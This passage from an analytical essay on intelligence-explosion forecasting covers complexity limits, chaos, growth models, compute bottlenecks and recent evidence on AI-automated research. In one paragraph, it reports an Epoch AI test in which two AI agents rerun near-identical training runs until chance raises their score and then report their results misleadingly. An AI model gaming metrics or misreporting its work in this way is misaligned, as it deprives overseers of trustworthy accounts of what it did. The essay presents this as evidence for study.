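With these invented scores, making several attempts adds 8 points, communication subtracts 2, and specialisation adds 11. If a study compared only the first and last arrangements, the whole 17-point gain would appear to come from teamwork.

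The researchers should run the test once on tasks that split into separate parts and once on tasks in which every step draws on all four fields. They could also limit how much the agents may write to each other. If the specialists kept their lead with 100-word messages, a loosely connected network would be enough for that kind of task. Otherwise, the task would need longer messages or a single model that combined all four fields.

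## Whether hard problems cap what greater intelligence can do

Heat, wiring and signal delays limit how much computation a system can do, but some problems stay hard even for a system that has plenty. Suppose a lock has n switches, each on or off, and opens for only one setting. Wrong settings give no clue to the right one, so a thief may have to try all 2ⁿ settings. At a billion tries a second, a lock with 60 switches could take about 37 years. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

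The worst-case complexity of a problem describes how the number of steps a solver may need grows with the problem's size. The lock's complexity is exponential, because every extra switch doubles the work. If a problem of size n needs n² steps, an example of polynomial complexity, a million times more computation lets a solver handle a problem 1,000 times larger. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, thinks this kind of hardness is a more reliable guide to what AI can do than "intelligence", a word with no technical definition. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) directs this point at people who expect a superintelligence to be unstoppable.

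### Naam's argument that self-improvement would fizzle

The novelist Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a rapid takeoff in two essays from 2014. Naam tells an interviewer in Gizmodo's *is it time to give up on the singularity* that smarter-than-human AI is possible in principle, but much harder than enthusiasts believe. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes the main argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability goes only √2, or 1.41, times as far, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.)

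The 70% figure can't be right, because, as Gwern points out, the AI could match itself just by making a copy. It also conflicts with Naam's starting point. If a team with an ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2, then under the square rule that AI can build one with an ability of 2√2, or 2.83. Naam's follow-up essay used a model of this kind. Successive generations then reach

1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → … → 4.

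Improvement continues, but ability never exceeds four times that of the original team. If each extra unit of ability instead multiplies the difficulty by e (about 2.7), the ceiling is about 3.1 times.

These ceilings hold only if every generation has the same computers and the same amount of time. If having 100 times as many computers is worth as much as 100 times the ability, using them raises the ceiling from 4 to 400 under the square rule, but only from 3.1 to 8.8 under the exponential rule. Naam's argument is therefore much stronger if designing minds is exponentially hard, but neither essay's examples show that it is. The model also leaves out how long each generation takes, which Ord considers pivotal.

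Walsh makes a more general version of the argument, in which an AI improves itself forever but its total improvement stays below some bound. Yampolskiy replies that diminishing returns can still add up to an unbounded total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, although each term is smaller than the last. But it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so growth like that would be unbounded but too slow to call an explosion.

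### Gwern's reply

Gwern reconstructs the case from complexity as a chain of claims:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
2. Nobody can solve hard tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

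The claim that hard problems cap what greater intelligence can do usually rests on worst cases and exact answers. The travelling salesman problem is intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, but programs have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. For a set of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Naam himself cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard, but AlphaFold now predicts most structures well enough to be useful without solving the worst cases.

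An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. A thief who can't try all 2⁸⁰ settings of a lock can look for where the owner wrote down the right one, or take the door off its hinges. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software.

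Encryption also shows the limits of this reply. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases seem to be hard, so an attacker who has only the encrypted message can't rely on getting an easy one. For some other problems, even finding an approximate answer is hard. A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a forum post named after Gwern's essay, argues that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate the answer in an average case. Average-case approximation is a better test than the worst case, but theorists have far fewer results about it.

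Gwern responds to claim 3 by noting that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster. In the same time, the faster agent can open a lock with only about ten more switches, but it can solve problems about 32 times as large if they take n² steps.

Claims 4 and 5 are the weakest, because small advantages often decide contests. Gwern calculates that the best chess engine of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. The calculation treats the expected score as the chance of winning and ignores draws. A shipping company that cut the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes could gain a large advantage over rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent.

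Brains may show diminishing returns to neuron count. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Yet humans remade the planet, which is good evidence that greater intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for a rapid takeoff, because evolution took millions of years to enlarge the brain.

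### What the proofs of late 2026 change

A computer can solve any problem in the class P in a polynomial number of steps. For problems in NP, it can check an answer in a polynomial number of steps, even if finding one seems much harder. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they were, and the methods were fast in practice, an AI could find a proof or a design almost as easily as it could check one.

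AI systems have recently settled two related questions. One was about 3-SAT, which is like a lock with a list of clues, each about three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (explained in Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026), the worst cases of such problems must take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of switches.

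OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever store a problem large enough to benefit. Gwern had suggested that a widely believed conjecture about hardness might turn out to be false. ETH did, but OpenAI's method makes no practical problem easier to solve.

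The other question was whether VP equals VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Computing a determinant takes only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Anthropic proved on 23 November 2026 that computing a permanent takes more than any polynomial number, and OpenAI proved the same later that day.

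Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's bound is the higher one, at about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps for an n-by-n matrix, while the best known method takes about 2^n. If we set an unspecified constant in the exponent to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ only for matrices with more than 134 million rows. The theorem therefore can't show that the permanent of a 100-by-100 matrix is infeasible to compute, although the best known method would take about 10³⁰ steps.

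The proofs also cover only methods that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary computers, which can also manipulate individual bits, might be much more powerful. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the two proofs. Fortnow considers it "far out of reach for man or machine", but Aaronson, who puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%, thinks a proof could come soon.

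Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't refute most of Gwern's reply, since it would concern worst cases of unlimited size. Some problems are already known to be undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Walsh gives this as a reason for doubting a singularity, but Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence doesn't require solving them. Yampolskiy's suggestion that quantum computers avoid most such limits is less convincing. They can't decide undecidable problems either, and Aaronson warns in his blog's motto that they won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

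### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Another recent theorem concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. The textbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in 2n³ steps, and many researchers hoped to reduce this to only slightly more than n², about the time it takes to write down the entries. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, which *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) re-derives. In November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper.

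At n = 10,000, going from n³ to n^2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of n^0.75, or 1,000, ignoring constant factors. If the new method's constant is 1,000 times as large as the textbook method's, the gain disappears. If it is a million times as large, the new method saves time only when n exceeds 100 million, and a matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries.

The lower bound limits AI developers less than it may seem to. If the exponent were 2, the best method would take 10 times fewer steps at n = 10,000 (a factor of n^0.25), again ignoring constants, so the theorem rules out about one order of magnitude of improvement at that size. By comparison, Forethought's method, corrected for GPT-6 Astra, leaves room for about 10 orders of magnitude of software improvement.

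Most of those 10 orders of magnitude would come from learning more with each operation, which the theorem doesn't limit. A model that learned equally well from a tenth as many examples would need about a tenth as many matrix multiplications. Developers can also avoid multiplying whole matrices exactly, as they already do by rounding numbers and using mixtures of experts.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

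More computation also runs into diminishing returns in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e, doubles every d days and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts

d × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that today's measurements are about 1,000 times as precise as a useful forecast has to be. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, the errors can double ten times before the forecast stops being useful, which takes 20 days. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast to 40 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it to 60. As with the switches on the lock, multiplying the effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the result.

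The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller disturbances grow faster. If an error takes four days to spread from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, two days from 250 to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on, it will reach 1,000 kilometres within eight days, however precise the initial measurements are. With realistic figures, the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is usually estimated at around two weeks.

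Forecasters don't seem to have reached such limits for hurricanes, given the recent gains from DeepMind's model. Chaos also affects averages less than details. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next July, but anyone can safely predict that July will be warmer than January.

An intelligent agent may also be able to control what it can't predict. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." If a robot balancing a pole corrects its errors ten times a second, errors that would double every second grow by only about 7% between corrections. This works because the robot can constantly measure and push the pole. To steer a storm, an agent would need sensors and machines across a large part of the atmosphere.

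Chaos therefore limits long-range plans that depend on exact forecasts. It hinders AI research much less, where a system can run an experiment, look at the result and adjust.

### How specialists can make a problem easier

A specialist has to try as many settings of the lock as a general reasoner does. The bounds on computing permanents, multiplying matrices and forecasting the weather also apply to both, and to any network of them. But a specialist can do better by solving a restricted version of the problem.

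Sorting a list is one of Gwern's examples. To sort a million items, a method that only compares pairs of items needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. If the items are people's ages, from 0 to 120, a program can instead count how many people have each age in one pass through the list. Permanents also become easy in special cases. For tables of 0s and 1s that describe certain networks drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, a program can find the permanent by calculating a determinant.

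A general reasoner that notices the restriction can use the same shortcut. Universal search would also find it eventually, but only with an impractical amount of computation. The specialist's advantage is largest when there is no time to look for a shortcut, or when engineers can build the restriction into a cheap chip. A specialist can also reject cases that don't fit, while a general reasoner has to handle whatever its users bring.

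### Hutter on speed and intelligence

Even if hard problems leave plenty of room for improvement, more computation may produce something other than greater intelligence. Hutter considers a society of AI agents in a simulated world and asks what they and people outside the simulation would notice.

If the agents and their world both run 1,000 times faster, the agents notice no change within their world, but a day outside it seems to last almost three years. If only the agents speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But they get less new information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much they can learn from that information. If the extra computation goes into creating more agents, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter sees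 no clear link between the number of participants in a decision and its quality.

Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would quickly fall behind, because an hour of activity would take 1,000 hours to watch. An advanced society would also have reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter concludes that outsiders might see a burst of speed without ever recognising an explosion of intelligence. This is plausible for a society that keeps to itself. But if its members sent out cures for diseases or designs for better chips, people could judge these inventions by their results without following the reasoning behind them. An outward explosion would be impossible to miss, because people would have to compete with it for resources.

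Whether intelligence explodes can also depend on how we measure it. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and programs improve steadily from 0.999 to 0.9995, a tiny gain on that scale. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the same improvement doubles the score from 1,000 to 2,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but suspects that the real world is far richer and may have no such upper limit.

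Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a society with a fixed amount of computation, even if its algorithms improve. This conflicts with Forethought's estimate for software, but Hutter gives no figure for how far algorithms could improve.

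## How fast an explosion could run and what would slow it first

Hutter gave no figure for how fast AI could improve on a fixed amount of computation, but several researchers have estimated it using models borrowed from economics. In these models, however distant the ceiling is, an explosion happens only if each advance in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

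### The standard growth equation

Most of the models use some form of the same equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale, and dA/dt the rate at which it rises. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r.

The constant k sets the initial speed, and r determines how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which gives three cases:

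- **r below 1.** Doublings get slower. If r is 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the last.
- **r equal to 1.** Every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- **r above 1.** Doublings get faster. If r is 2, each takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 24 months, then the next takes 12, the one after that 6, and so on. The total never exceeds 48 months, so A becomes infinite at that point. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

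Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation could still describe AI progress well for a while, until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

Recent versions of the equation build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. In that model, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, and β measures how quickly. If A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, and r equals 1 + λ − β.

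Small differences in these numbers can determine whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.8, and each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last.

Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. The model may therefore underestimate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

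### An explosion in software alone

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software alone could sustain an explosion. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research, and that the number and quality of chips stay fixed from then on. As in Drexler's account, no single system has to modify itself.

AI labour would be plentiful under these assumptions. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies might be thousands of times slower than a human expert, in which case ten million would match only a few thousand experts. But software efficiency was doubling about every six months, so this handicap would shrink. As a rough guess,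 the extra labour might cut that doubling time to a month or two.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. In a simple example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, and progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start.

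The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson measure the distance from this point by the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. They also use the letter r for this, but it is not the exponent in the growth equation, although both have a threshold of 1. (If researchers never duplicate work, returns of 3 correspond to an exponent of about 1.67.)

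Epoch AI has estimated these returns for several kinds of software. The last column below shows how long each doubling would take relative to the previous one if AI did all the research.

| Type of software | Estimated returns | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Game-playing AI (learning from less data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
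| Solvers for problems like 3-SAT | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight of these. They argue that the true figure for language models could be up to twice as high because of improvements made after the main training run. It could perhaps be twice as high again because new abilities count as well as efficiency. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it.

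The data are weaker than this conclusion suggests. The plausible range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and the two adjustments are guesses. Epoch AI also measured research effort by counting people who published papers, and its figures come from years when researchers had more and better chips each year. If some of the progress attributed to researchers depended on extra chips, the estimate will be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

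Even a fizzle could be fast. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month and that returns are 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five doublings would take only about 300 days and make the software 32 times as good. If returns were 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

### Why generation time matters

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, but AI improves in steps. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round the loop, and the volume rises a step each time it does. In AI research, one round can take months or years.

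The generation time is the length of a round. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first round took six months and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would take one year. If the first round took a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, as in the sum that Yampolskiy used against Walsh.

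The size of each improvement has little effect on whether growth reaches a singularity. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of its own capability. The next four generations reach 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if each generation takes six months, capability is still finite at every date. A system that gains only one unit per round, however, will pass every finite level by a fixed date if its rounds shorten fast enough. Ord therefore expects that if an explosion happens, growth will probably be faster than exponential for a time without heading for a singularity.

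In a 1985 model by Solomonoff, computer chips double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those chips take over the research that makes them faster. The first doubling takes 24 months and makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5. If this continued forever, speed would become infinite after 48 months. A minimum generation time would prevent this because the doublings could not keep getting shorter.

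If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months, but every later one takes a full month. Forethought estimates that conventional chips could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 21.6 doublings. Those doublings would take about 63 months, compared with just under 48 without the minimum. The table gives the result for other minimum times.

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude |
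|---|---|
| No minimum | 48 months |
| One week | 51 months |
| One month | 63 months |
| Three months | 98 months |
| Six months | 154 months |
| One year | 271 months |

In this example, the minimum doubling time affects the length of the takeoff much more than the ceiling does. With a minimum of one month, raising the ceiling tenfold adds only about 3.3 months, while raising the minimum to one year adds more than 17 years. Chip-makers have to design new chips and equip factories, so a year per doubling is more realistic for hardware than a month. A takeoff that depended on hardware alone would then last decades, unless each generation of chips brought much more than one doubling.

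### Ceilings and phases

Ord also separates several limits that people often treat as one. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Long before AI reaches that level, it might run out of matter and energy in the solar system, or reach the limit of what silicon chips or neural networks can do. It might also lack training data for some skills, particularly those that people rarely put into words. The AI system that starts the explosion may also have flaws that end the process early. An explosion could therefore end far below the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels.

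Progress can also reach a maximum speed before it reaches any of these ceilings. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools around it. A better method for the main training run takes months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly unless the slower loops also make progress.

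If generation time has a floor and each generation improves capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and capability grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
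4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Under this account, research accelerates most while AI is replacing human researchers, and this rapid acceleration ends when humans are no longer the slowest part of the process. Progress could still be extremely fast after that. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

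### The compute bottleneck

The argument for a software explosion assumes that a fixed stock of chips can keep up with a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists describe such a situation with a production function, a formula for how much work two inputs can produce together. If labour L and research compute K have equal weight, a common version is

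research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, s is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L). With one unit of each input, research effort is 1. Increasing labour alone tenfold raises it to about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that adding labour alone can raise research effort without limit. When σ is exactly 1, the general formula is undefined, and economists use the square root of K × L instead.

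| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when software improvements alone could cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, returns to research need only exceed 1, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and an explosion can happen only if better software makes further improvements easier to find. They think this condition is unlikely to hold, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

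To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers are good substitutes. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which gives a σ of 2.58.

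The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, and not just a certain amount of compute. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. In that case, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour can't make up for a shortage of large experiments at all.

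Both estimates have serious problems. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, so the lower estimate might be badly wrong. The higher estimate fails a different check. If total compute were what mattered, adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it did. Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

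The estimates therefore leave the main question open, and even with a σ slightly below 1, AI could still greatly increase research effort. With equal weights, unlimited labour could raise research effort at most 16-fold if σ were 0.8, and 512-fold if it were 0.9. With σ at 0.9, a million times as much labour would raise effort about 88-fold. Such a bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after research had become very fast.

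An explosion can also fail to happen when σ is exactly 1, if compute matters much more than labour. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute has a weight of about two-thirds. If so, extra labour contributes only a third as much as Eth and Davidson's calculation assumes, and returns have to exceed 3 instead of 1. Most of their best-guess range of 1 to 4 would be too low.

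### Whether better algorithms need bigger computers

Past software progress may have depended on growing compute, because some new methods help large models much more than small ones. Suppose a method's advantage grows with the fourth root of the compute used for training. If developers use five times as much compute each year, that advantage grows by about half each year without any new ideas. If measured software efficiency triples each year, this effect accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and efficiency would only double each year once compute stopped growing.

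The size of this effect is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu mention the related possibility that some algorithms lose value as models grow, because what worked well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4. Fixed compute would then be less of a disadvantage, since researchers would not have to keep replacing methods that had stopped working. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of training compute as a separate bottleneck, alongside compute for experiments and for running the AI researchers.

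Supporters of a software explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson expect training runs and experiments to speed up as software improves, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu counter that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments that can be run at the size of the leading model, because the algorithms improve that model and the experiments equally.

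Which of them is right depends on what researchers need to test. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments on models as capable as last year's. But if it uses the whole gain to make its leading model more capable, and has to test ideas at that model's scale, it can run no more experiments than before. Similarly, a tenfold gain can make the next model much better or its training much shorter, but developers can't use the full gain for both.

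AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. If they can predict how a method will work at full size from a run a thousandth as large, they can do a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large test. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this speeds up research without changing whether an explosion happens. But if AI kept getting better at these predictions, the limit on experiments would keep rising.

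Companies can also buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that at 2023 prices, hardware able to do as much computation as a human brain cost about $15,000. If software made each such machine as productive as an average American worker, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, even without further technological progress. Investment delays of a few years would lower this rate only slightly. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years, which is explosive by economists' standards but much slower than software that doubles every few days.

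### How much AI research AI can do

A shortage of compute can hold back automated researchers only once AI is able to do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before that and leaves compute shortages aside. Efficiency gains allow more AI workers to run on the same chips, while capability gains let AI do tasks that previously only people could do. Because research tasks depend on each other, adding AI workers to the tasks they can already do brings little benefit once people have moved to the tasks that only people can do.

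In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two AI agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

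Neither agent came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% in equal time, because it slowed training. The method also seems to have come from existing ones. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both reported their results misleadingly. Someone would therefore have to check all their research by hand, which would use up some of the labour that automation is supposed to save.

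Newer models did better partly because they had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing that method, but didn't match the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Their test covers one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed on other problems, and it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up human researchers. But the case for a software explosion requires AI that can replace a research team, and the test is good evidence that the leading models of mid-2026 could not yet do so.

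Anthropic's figures from September 2026 measure how much AI contributes to everyday research work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main figure, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) explains the method in Chinese. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

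Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The increase over six months is large, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If all tasks used to take equally long and Claude now instantly finished the 26% it leads, then by Amdahl's law research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, not counting any speedup from Claude's help on the remaining tasks. Because Claude did the rating, the figure may also contain errors that a human rater would have noticed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would allow them to check the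 figure.

OpenAI has reported progress on a larger part of the loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training. This comes closer to an AI system producing a successor, but Luna was smaller than Sol. An explosion requires AI to produce something better than itself, and to do the parts of the process that nobody yet knows how to do.

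This evidence suggests that the remaining human tasks slow the loop most at present. If AI takes over those tasks, the likeliest constraints on software are experiments and training time. Companies could then relieve the shortage of compute only as fast as they could build chip factories and power stations. All of these would slow an explosion long before the physical limits on computation could stop it.

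### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most useful experiment would measure σ directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomised compute budgets, which would avoid guessing σ from companies' spending. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can copy agents exactly. They could give some teams ten times as many agents, others ten times as much compute for experiments, and others both, then compare how much each team improved a training method. With equal weights, ten times as many agents would raise research effort 1.8-fold if σ were 0.5, but 4.3-fold if it were 2. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger models, where compute may matter more.

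Researchers could test how much software progress depends on scale by training models of several sizes with old and new methods. If the new methods helped small models as much as large ones, software could probably keep improving after compute stopped growing. If most of the advantage appeared only in large models, past rates of progress would be a poor guide to an explosion on fixed hardware.

Further tests like Epoch AI's could show when AI becomes able to do whole projects. Each round would need several recent inventions unseen by the models and the same compute budget as the round before. Independent researchers would also need to rerun the winning methods to catch inflated results. Tests of shorter tasks are becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that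 these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time a person would need for the longest tasks an AI system can reliably complete. Ord points out that this number could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the type of task tested, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from experience.

Better measurements would also improve the forecasts. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work worries that readers will mistake formal calculations for evidence when many of the inputs are guesses. But even accurate measurements of recent growth couldn't prove that a singularity was coming. If monthly growth started at 10% and rose by ten percentage points every month, capability would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Ord shows that the outcome depends on the whole course of growth, so a short stretch of data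 can make an explosion seem more or less likely but can't confirm it or rule it out.

For this reason, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training that rewards correct answers. Suppose a company's generation time fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, with each model four times as capable as the last. Growth would accelerate, and regulators would have little time to respond. If the generation time instead stayed at three months, capability would still grow 256-fold a year, but the rate would be steady enough to plan for.
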